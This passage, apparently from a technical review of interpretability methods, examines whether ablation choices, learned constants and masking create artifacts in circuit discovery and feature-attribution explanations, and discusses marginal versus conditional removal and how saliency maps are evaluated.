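### Can the learned constant create an artifact?

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) describes one way to fit these constants. Each component's constant starts at the component's mean, and gradient descent adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps to lower the model's error on the task, stopping early if the error on separate prompts no longer improves. The search for a circuit then uses all the fitted constants.

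This loss doesn't keep the constant close to values that the component actually produces. In the five-unit network, replacing all three $b$ units with 1 gives the correct output of 3. Replacing them with 0 also gives 3, but through the hidden pathway, so both constants have zero loss. Starting from the mean, like starting all gates at 1, makes the natural solution more likely but doesn't rule out the other one.

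A constant can also improve the score without restoring anything. Suppose the correct answer is always "is" or "are", and "are" is correct on 80% of the prompts. A constant that makes the model favor "are" on every prompt then gets 80% right. This shortcut doesn't work on IOI because the names change between prompts, but a constant could still push the model towards a general strategy, such as choosing the name that appears only once. The procedure in *MIB* also fits each constant while the rest of the model is intact, whereas a circuit search removes most of the model at once, so the constants may not work well in combination.

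In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits for IOI and four for completing Python documentation. They counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They fitted the constants to reproduce the full model's probabilities, including its mistakes.

Compared with mean ablation, the learned constants raised agreement on the model's correct answers for all eight circuits, by 0.5 to 24 percentage points. On the model's errors, agreement rose for four circuits and fell for the other four, by as much as 12 points. If the constants only removed spoofing, agreement on errors should have risen too. The pattern suggests they partly steer the circuit towards the right answers. On IOI this could be because only 1% of the prompts used for fitting were errors, but on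 the documentation task about a third were. The comparison doesn't show whether the constants activate hidden pathways.

### What causal scrubbing demands

A circuit can pass a test with one convenient replacement value and fail with others. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets a stricter standard. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, the circuit must still work when a part that is irrelevant under the explanation is set to any value it takes on ordinary text. The explanation must also be right about the parts it keeps. For example, if a neuron is supposed to exceed some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string, any normal value above that threshold should work equally well.

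Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. They used mean ablation, which sets each irrelevant part to its mean and so tests the circuit's tolerance at only one value. In early experiments, they found the full tolerance condition "much harder to satisfy", even without the condition on interchangeable values, which they met only for some tasks. They give no figures comparing mean ablation with the full tolerance condition.

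Circuits fail more easily under random values than under the mean partly because random values, like independent noise, can break relations between units. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points. Two nodes outside the circuit add $n$ and $-n$ to that lead, where $n$ is 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest. The two contributions always cancel in the full model, and mean ablation sets both to zero, so the circuit is always right under mean ablation. If a test draws the two values from separate prompts, their sum is −6 a quarter of the time, and the circuit gives the wrong answer. If it draws both from the same prompt, they still cancel. A failure under random values therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit is missing something.

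Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation does little harm to faithfulness, because unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the nodes it leaves out, and even then they should hurt performance much more often than they help. This is reasonable for a circuit that someone proposes without looking at the score. But their search selected nodes for low loss under mean ablation, and they tuned its settings over 256 pruning runs for each task and model, so it can find the rare combinations that help.

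They also have evidence that doesn't depend on ablation. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the full model to close the wrong number of brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction concerns real text and an unaltered network, so an artifact of mean ablation can't explain its success. However, this evidence supports only one circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication of the main results and evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations.

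Resampling is a weaker test when the replacement activations come from a prompt too similar to the original. In one of the Python tasks, each prompt has a partner that uses the same variable name. Swapping activations between partners leaves the name in place, so a circuit can score well even if it lacks the part that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found it easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Although the activations came from real prompts, the replacement removed too little information, which raised the scores.

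### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of the same size. Their score is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts or, for one task, any valid answer. They always used resample ablation when measuring these answers, even when they changed the ablation used for the score.

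They first took 14 known circuits and swapped some of their parts for others, without any search. Four came from published studies of pretrained models, and ten from small models built to contain a known mechanism. In one of the published tasks, the model has to complete a date range with a later year. Under resample ablation, the worse altered circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs. Under zero ablation, it scored better in 53.4%, and in those pairs its rate of acceptable answers was on average 25.5 percentage points lower.

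They then compared circuits found by four search methods. One method, Edge-SP, learns gates on connections in the style of subnetwork probing. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit got the better score.

| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, all four methods | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Pretrained models, Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
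| Models with built-in mechanisms, all four methods | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

Only the replacement values change within each row, so they cause the increase from left to right. This is good evidence that unnatural activations distort the score. However, the comparison overstates the advantage of resampling, because the second measure also uses resampling and so agrees better with a score that does the same. The test also can't show which circuit is closest to the mechanism in the undisturbed model, since both measures replace everything outside the circuit.

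Many of the wrong rankings under resampling were minor. Among the altered circuits in pretrained models, the median loss from following the score was 1 percentage point, and the loss was 5 points or more in only 333 of 2,879 wrong rankings. Under zero ablation, the median was 14 points. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the two measures capture different things. A small shift in probabilities can flip an answer when two candidates are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere may leave the answer the same. This disagreement comes from the objective, so it would remain even if the activations were perfectly natural.

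To test the cause directly, Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the full model on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair and required the ranking to be right on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resample ablation. They had sorted the signals into groups, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

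The result shows that the rankings depend on what surrounds the circuit, but it doesn't distinguish spoofing from deletion. Restoring a signal both removes a misleading value and brings back information about the prompt. If the better circuit lacked an important input, restoring that input would correct the ranking even if the replacement value had not been misleading. It would also help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

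### Different circuits with the same accuracy

In May 2026, Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenged the assumption that each task has one circuit. They used gates on the connections of GPT-2 small, with a loss that rewards correct answers, a small circuit, and poor performance by the connections left over. Once they had found a circuit $R$, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections:

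$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\text{Sigmoid}(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, and $l_e$ is the learned number that leans gate $e$ towards open or closed.

For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both answered every prompt correctly under zero ablation, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search to obtain 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

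The loss explains part of this variety. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning from several starting points. The two least similar IOI circuits shared 34% of their combined connections with the method's usual KL loss, but 6% with a loss that rewards only the right answer. Many more circuits can choose between two names than can reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

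The replacement values also affect which connections a search keeps. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those with little effect. Chen and colleagues ran it with the connections in different orders. When it used activations from other prompts as replacements, its IOI circuits had 29% of their combined connections in common. With zero ablation, this fell to 4%, and the average circuit grew from 353 to 2,195 connections. Zero ablation may force the search to keep many connections only because removing them would send misleading values to later parts of the model. The circuits also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

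Starting from the 11 shared connections, Chen and colleagues found a circuit with three connections that still solved 86.7% of IOI prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 of layer 10 and then to the output. McDougall and colleagues had studied copy suppression in this head, which lowers the scores of earlier words it attends to. The three-connection circuit keeps the path that supplies the content the head copies, but sets to zero the inputs that determine where it attends. The head should then attend to all positions equally. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

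If this explanation is right, the tiny circuit solves the task by a method that exists only under zero ablation, because the head's attention in the full model depends on the text. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results from cutting connections in the full model also suggest that the model does not rely on the chain. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they cut any one of the three connections, but dropped to about 31% when they cut any two. A single cut already breaks the chain, so the drop must come from some other effect of the cuts.

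Other differences between circuits reflect genuine redundancy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, where a model that has seen "A B C D" must later continue "A B C" with "D". The tokens were rare, common or in between. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also left the computation intact.

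Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different selections from one redundant mechanism. Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that no component is essential, but their 11 shared connections still solved over 90% of IOI prompts. However, when they split IOI into its two word orders, they found accurate circuits without the three-connection core. Redundancy therefore seems to explain much of the variety in both studies, and it can do so without unnatural activations.

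The opposite problem is that one circuit can contain several mechanisms and still score well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's lead for the right answer that the circuit recovers. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined parts from both, but its score did not show this. The problem comes from averaging over all prompts, so better replacement values would not help.

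### Circuits that succeed where the model fails

An explanation of a model should also account for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits do this in September 2026, using the measure of agreement described above. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model under mean ablation.

| IOI circuit | Model correct | Model wrong |
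|---|---|---|
| Published by hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (ranks connections by gradients), 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit, which was found by hand, recovered 96% of the model's average lead for the correct name, so a circuit can score well on the usual measure and still fail to reproduce the model's errors. Edge Pruning had the lowest agreement on errors even though its loss compares the circuit with the model's output. The model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so ignoring those prompts barely affects a search's objective. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to only 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

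Replacement values seem to matter less. Resample ablation raised the published circuit's agreement on errors from 15.2% to 40.6%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. The gain may come from the noise that resampling adds, since choosing at random between the two possible names would reproduce half of the errors.

Most of the missing errors came from parts that the circuit left out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back at particular positions in the prompt and selected 63 such additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reached a median of 29.3% agreement on errors. A simple bias towards the wrong name reached 20.4%, so the added heads do more than make errors more frequent.

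Zhang and colleagues also used the added heads to find how some errors arise. These heads retrieve information from the object in the prompt, such as a bone that one person gives to another. Replacing only this information with what the heads would retrieve from "snack" restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object affects which name the model chooses, although it is irrelevant to the task as people define it. The published circuit omits this influence because it describes how to solve IOI, and mean ablation fixes the influence at its average.

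Errors are also harder to reproduce because the model chooses them by a narrow margin more often than it does correct answers. On science questions, one circuit for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1 agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to correct answers with similarly narrow margins, where agreement was only 46.7%. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit after margins were matched in the same way.

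### Gates on models with random weights

Choosing which parts to keep is a form of training, so a search may build a solution that the model never learned. Suppose a unit adds up 20 random weights between −1 and 1. Gates can select any of $2^{20}$ (about a million) subsets of these weights. The possible totals lie roughly between −5 and 5, about 0.00001 apart on average. The search can therefore set the unit to almost any value in that range, even though none of its weights have been trained.

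Researchers can check for this with a version of the parameter-randomisation test, by running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds an equally small and accurate circuit there, the accuracy comes from the search. Cao, Sanh and Rush made a similar comparison for subnetwork probing, which tests whether a model encodes a property by learning gates on its existing weights. The usual method trains a small new network on the model's internal states instead. The gates scored lower than the new network on random models and higher on pretrained ones, so they are less able to learn the task by themselves, though they may still learn some of it.

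That result concerns gates on single weights and linguistic properties, so it doesn't establish how well gates on connections would solve IOI in a random model. The 32,500 connections of GPT-2 small allow far more subsets than the 20 weights above, although each connection carries a whole vector and gives less precise control than a weight. Chen and colleagues explain their many circuits with a similar counting argument. They prove, under certain assumptions, that there are so many subsets that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. The proof holds whether or not the full model uses each of these subsets to solve the task.

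In the runs that Chen and colleagues report with "random initialisation", the gates start from random values but the model is already trained. These runs measure how much the result varies between searches. Repeating them on a GPT-2 small with random weights would show how much of the 100% accuracy the gates can produce without anything the model has learned.

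## Is the network's answer to an unnatural input the wrong answer?

Most remedies for artifacts are based on the assumption that an explanation shouldn't rely on inputs or activations that training would never produce. But if faint marks in the sky make a classifier drop its label, the classifier's calculation for that image is still correct. Anyone who calls the mask an artifact needs a reason to discount that calculation. Researchers have debated this reason mostly with tabular data, where each feature has a name and simple cases have exact answers.

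### Three choices in every removal

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to study, and how to summarise the effects of many removals. Learned masks and random masks both fit this scheme. The methods in the table all study the class score for a single image, so they differ only in how they remove features and how they summarise the effects.

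| Method | How it removes pixels | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion masks of Fong and Vedaldi | Blur | Finds a subset with a low score |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | Finds a subset with a high score |
| Masking network of Dabkowski and Gal | Preset fill | Splits the image into a high-scoring and a low-scoring part |
| FIDO with a generator | Generated content | Finds a subset with a high score |
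| RISE | Zeros | Averages the score over masks that keep a pixel |

The first choice defines a function $F$ that assigns a score to every subset of kept features. Covert and colleagues require that $F$ ignore the values of the removed features. Blur doesn't meet this requirement, because a blurred copy still depends on the pixels it replaces. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and only the full set gives the network's output on the original input. The other scores depend on what the researcher puts in place of the missing features.

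The summary determines how much one odd score matters. Such a score hardly changes an average over many subsets, such as RISE or a Shapley value, but a search for a small subset with a high score may return the subset that produced it. Artifacts in learned masks therefore come from combining a fill that produces odd scores with a search over subsets that can select them.

The framework covers only features that are fully kept or fully removed. A mask value of 0.95 does neither, so a continuous mask can also exploit inputs that don't correspond to any subset of features, such as the pattern of 5% dimming in the 10,000-pixel example.

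### Conditional and marginal removal

The ideal score behind FIDO, an average over everything that could plausibly replace the missing features, is one of two common averages. With $x_K$ for the kept features and $X_R$ for the removed ones, which vary at random, they are

$$F_{\text{cond}}(x_K)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K,X_R)\mid X_K=x_K\big],\qquad F_{\text{marg}}(x_K)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K,X_R)\big].$$

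Conditional removal draws the missing values only from cases that match the kept features, while marginal removal draws them from all cases. If a mask keeps the upper half of a beach photograph, conditional removal fills the lower half with scenes that could occur under that sky, but marginal removal may paste in the lower half of a kitchen. Ideally, FIDO would average over the conditional fills.

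Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also prove that, with conditional removal, every removal-based explanation can be interpreted in terms of the information that features carry.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, object that it credits features the model ignores. In their example, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 in half of all cases and both 1 in the other half. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. The table shows the average output for the input $(1,1)$.

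| Kept features | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so both features get a Shapley value of 0.25. Under marginal removal, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

A learned mask can be more wrong than a Shapley value because it selects features instead of dividing credit among them. With conditional removal, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so the preservation game may return only $x_2$ and leave out $x_1$, the one feature the model uses. In the deletion game, removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output, because its value can still be inferred from $x_2$. The same error occurs with a photograph when a generator repaints a horse's head from its hooves.

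The choice between marginal and conditional removal also applies to gates. Resample ablation resembles marginal removal, since it takes a component's value from another prompt. If two components always have equal outputs, conditional removal of either one would restore its exact value from the other. Each component would then look unnecessary, even if later layers use only one of them.

### The case for accepting the answer

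Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They separate the properties of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Height and weight are related in people, but anyone can enter a height of 190 cm and a weight of 30 kg. The inputs are the causes of the output, so the way to find out what one of them does is to set it and leave the others alone. In the notation of causal inference, $do(X_K=x_K)$ means that someone sets the features to these values instead of merely observing them. The other inputs then keep their usual joint distribution, which gives

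$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_K=x_K)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_K,X_R)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the output. This is marginal removal. On this view, an input that never occurs in the data is a legitimate experiment, and the model's answer to it is evidence of how the model works.

They also compared the two averages on linear models, taking the correct credit for feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's weight. Shapley values with marginal removal came closer to this standard, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. However, this formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so that result was almost certain. A linear model also has the same weights everywhere, so an impossible input reveals the same weights as an ordinary one, which is not guaranteed for a deep network.

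### Regions that the data never constrained

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the set of inputs the data can produce, and marginal removal routinely creates inputs outside it. They point out that many different models give identical outputs everywhere on the manifold, and that training can't distinguish between them.

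With two features that are always equal, one such model is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2).$$

It gives the same output as $f$ on every input that occurs, because the bracketed term is zero on those inputs. But for the input $(1,1)$, marginal removal gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 5.5 and $x_2$ a Shapley value of −5. Conditional removal gives each of them 0.25, as it did for $f$. A preservation mask that keeps only $x_1$ gets an average score of 6 under marginal removal, even though the full input scores 1.

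A supporter of marginal removal can fairly reply that $g$ contains the factor 10, and that someone who might receive unusual inputs should know about it. But any other factor would have fit the data equally well. Although the score of 6 reflects a property of $g$, it doesn't show what $g$ learned from the data or why $g(1,1) = 1$.

Frye and colleagues show that a network's freedom to change its outputs outside the data can also hide its dependence on a feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. Conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks. An auditor who looked only at the marginal value would conclude that the dependence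 on sex was gone, although almost every prediction was unchanged. However, the conditional value can't distinguish a network that uses a person's sex directly from one that infers it from other entries.

Another of their experiments has a known correct explanation. They generated rows of 20 numbers. In an ordinary row, the numbers are all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five are near the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest model separated the two kinds of row perfectly, so the correct explanation for an outlier should rank the first five features highest. With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations did not do this at the lowest noise level, and two thirds did not at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

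This happened because marginal removal creates outliers by combining values from different rows. The forest correctly treats a row with some values near 0 and others near 1 as unusual. The mistake is to use its output for the combined row to explain its output for the original one. An explanation can therefore be misleading even when the model responds sensibly to an unnatural input.

Natural inputs bring a different problem, because as models approach the true probabilities, any two that predict equally well get the same explanation, however differently they calculate their answers. Frye and colleagues show that the conditional scores of such models become $p(y\mid x_K)$, the probability of the label given the kept features. In a test on survey data about drug use, they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features, and the accuracy gains from adding each feature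 agreed with the conditional explanation of a single fixed model. Frye and colleagues count this agreement as a strength because the explanation shows which features are predictive.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right average depends on the purpose. Marginal removal is suited to explaining how a particular model works, and conditional removal to learning about the world from the data.

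Their example for the first purpose is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal removal. The test favours marginal removal because both change one input at a time without adjusting the related ones. The test still matches the applicant's situation if the applicant can change one entry without affecting the others.

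For the second purpose, they used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal when the model tended to pick one gene from each group of related genes, because it also credits relatives of the genes the model picked. When they used a model that spreads its weights over related genes, marginal removal worked about as well and took seconds instead of six hours.

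The most direct example of the disagreement is a model of five-year mortality that Chen and colleagues trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not on body mass index. Conditional removal still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features the model uses. That is a mistake if the question is which features the model uses, but it could be useful to someone who wants to know whether a model indirectly depends on a feature its designers left out.

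*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which accounts for how features affect each other. If smoking raises blood pressure and a model reads only blood pressure, the method credits smoking for its indirect effect. This requires knowing at least part of the features' causal order. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of features together requires causal context. Pixels have no obvious causal order, so this approach is hard to apply to image masks.

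A learned mask usually serves the first purpose, because it should explain one network. Chen and colleagues would then recommend marginal removal, which also produces the most unnatural inputs for an optimiser to exploit. They note that the conflict disappears when features are independent, since both averages are then the same. They suggest describing the data by independent factors, but neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent.

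### What readers expect an explanation to reflect

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a single trained model's prediction changes after someone replaces certain features, the cause is unambiguously the replacement. They are responding to a common argument against unnatural inputs, based on an observation by Hooker and colleagues that when a model does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing information or the shift away from the training data. Hase and colleagues reason that training on such inputs would have produced a different model, so the answers it might have given don't change what caused this model's prediction to change.

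Hase and colleagues suggest that when people hear a feature was "important" to a model, they expect this to reflect how the model learned, from its data, to treat the feature as evidence. They argue that explanations based on out-of-distribution inputs don't meet this expectation. The model couldn't learn from its data how to treat such inputs, so its output depends largely on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from the designer's choices. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that give people a different kind of information than they expect.

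They illustrate this with BERT, a language model that has a placeholder token for hidden words. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with the placeholder. Every prediction is then compared with the output for the same input, the placeholder alone, which never appeared in the dictionary.

Suppose two such models agree on every word in the dictionary. Both are 95% confident that "excellent" is positive and that "awful" is negative. The first model rates the placeholder as 50% positive, so hiding either word lowers its confidence by 45 points. The second rates it as 90% positive, so hiding "excellent" lowers its confidence by 5 points and hiding "awful" lowers it by 85. A reader would conclude that the second model had learned little from "excellent", although the models differ only on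 the placeholder, for which neither had any training labels.

The argument works well for this example, but the example is extreme because it removes the whole input. When only some words are removed from a longer text, the rest still resemble the training data. BERT's response to the placeholder may also not be arbitrary, because its original training used the placeholder to mark hidden words that it learned to guess. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also affect models on ordinary inputs. Two models with different seeds may have learned to use different evidence, in which case their explanations should differ. Hase and colleagues do not establish how strongly seeds and priors influence explanations, which they leave to future work.

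The argument is stronger for optimised masks than for random ones. An optimiser searches for inputs with extreme scores, which are most likely to occur where the training data constrained the model least.

### Training on masked inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a masked copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, so the model learns what to predict when most of a text is missing. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of normally trained BERT models.

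| Dataset | Usual training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| MultiRC | 69.0% | 67.8% |

The average loss is 0.7 percentage points. Hase and colleagues regard it as small but consistent.

They tested robustness on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the drop in accuracy. Counterfactual training reduced this drop by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of hiding a token, such as replacing it with a placeholder or deleting it.

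Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the masked inputs are to the model, but the proxy is imperfect because training on masked inputs may also make a model better at predicting from partial text. In models trained the usual way, replacing the hidden tokens with plausible ones from a language model often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. The resulting texts probably look more natural than texts full of placeholders, but the new words can change a sentence's meaning, so a different answer may well be correct.

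They also measured how much a search could change the model's confidence. Their best search method starts from ten random selections of tokens, swaps a kept token for a hidden one, and accepts the swap if the score improves. The table shows the fall in confidence, in percentage points, when the model receives only the selected tokens and when it receives the text without them. A negative value means confidence rose.

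| Dataset | Selected tokens only, usual training | Selected tokens only, counterfactual training | Selected tokens removed, usual training | Selected tokens removed, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.8 | −20.3 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

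After counterfactual training, predictions were harder for the search to destroy in all five datasets. Hase and colleagues take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push confidence to 0 or 1. The models may also have learned to use several clues at once, so losing some matters less.

Preserving a prediction became clearly harder only on SNLI. On Evidence Inference, the model was still about 20 points more confident on the selected tokens than on the full text. The hidden tokens may have counted against the answer, but the search may also have found an artifact that the new training didn't remove.

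The search can reach these scores without a gradient. Hase and colleagues also adapted Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search to masks that keep or hide whole tokens. With the same limit of about 1,000 passes through the model, the gradient search did worse than trying random selections on all five datasets, for both kinds of score.

### Does this explain a different model?

Counterfactual training changes the model's weights, so an explanation of the new model may not hold for the old one. Hase and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they compare their method with training a separate model to evaluate explanations. A separate evaluator may not reflect the model that does the task, whereas counterfactual training produces one model that makes the predictions and handles masked inputs. They add that it would be a mistake to prefer an ordinary model for its better explanation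 scores when those scores come from unintended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Training on masked inputs is a good answer for developers who can choose how to train their model. It doesn't help a hospital that has bought a finished classifier, or anyone else who has to explain an existing model. By the reasoning Hase and colleagues used to reject the common argument, this training produces a different model and leaves the first model's predictions unexplained.

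Optimised masks may be out of distribution even for the new model. A typical Evidence Inference text has 480 tokens, which allows about $10^{40}$ different selections of 24 tokens. Ten rounds of training on the dataset's 7,958 texts include only about 80,000 masked copies, all with random selections, while a search looks for exceptional ones. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match would require training on the selections that explanation methods actually produce, which could take up to 1,000 times as many passes through the model. When they reduced the computation by using such selections only in the last round, the results were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models.

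They answer De Cao and colleagues' criticism that a search may return a single 8 when the model must have counted all the digits. If the best solution to an optimisation problem is unsatisfactory, they argue, the objective must be missing something that people care about. They think researchers should first define what it means for a model to use a feature, then search for features that meet the definition. The same reply applies to artifacts, because an objective that rewards keeping a score high with few features doesn't require the model to have used those features on the original input.

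## How can one test whether a mask rests on an artifact?

An optimised mask scores well because the search kept changing it until it did, so measuring that score again adds little. A useful test changes something the search relied on, such as the fill, the label or the network, and checks whether the result holds. The scores researchers use most often to compare explanation methods change very little of what the search relied on.

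### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion score, which Wagner and colleagues used for FGVis, is the average class probability as researchers remove pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as they restore the pixels in the same order to a black or blurred image, so higher is better.

Both scores are close to what a learned mask optimises, so a good score is weak evidence for the mask, as it was for FGVis. Maps that can't explain anything can also score well. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A random map had a deletion score of 0.45, better than three of the six, including Fong and Vedaldi's masks at 0.58. A blurry blob in the centre of every picture had a better insertion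 score than four of the five earlier methods, and it beat all five on the saliency metric. Objects in this dataset are usually near the centre, so the blob often covers them.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) reports a similar check on five convolutional networks and three datasets. The check included a random map and the output of an edge detector, and a good score should rank these two last. The deletion score ranked the random map last in only 2 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset. The random map's average score was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 (lower is better).

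Nieradzik and colleagues blame the zeroed pixels, which the network may treat as an additional object. A random map zeroes pixels across the whole image and can destroy the prediction without identifying any evidence for it.

### Adversarial values instead of holes

Nieradzik and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves no holes in the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they add or subtract 1 at every pixel, choosing the sign that raises the network's error. The altered image looks the same as the photograph. They then restore the original values in the order given by the map and record how quickly the class probability recovers. The table compares this score with the usual ones. Its fourth column gives the share of steps at which the probability moved in the expected direction or stayed the same. The last column gives the average agreement between the 15 rankings of methods,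 where 1 means identical rankings.

| Score | Random map last | Edge map second to last | Steps in the expected direction | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 65% | 0.24 |
| Insertion from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Changes of 1 brightness level | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 97% | 0.47 |

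The new score passes the checks with uninformative maps, but it has a bias of its own. For a change this small, the rise in the error $L$ is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_u \frac{1}{255}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_u}\right|,$$

with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Restoring a pixel recovers that pixel's term, so the best possible order ranks pixels by the size of their gradient. The two methods at the top of the ranking were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the plain gradient. The score therefore favours gradient maps by construction, including the plain gradient that Fong and Vedaldi rejected as an explanation.

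The score can't detect the artifact in the 10,000-pixel example either. All the weights there have the same size, so restoring the pixels in any order gives the same curve.

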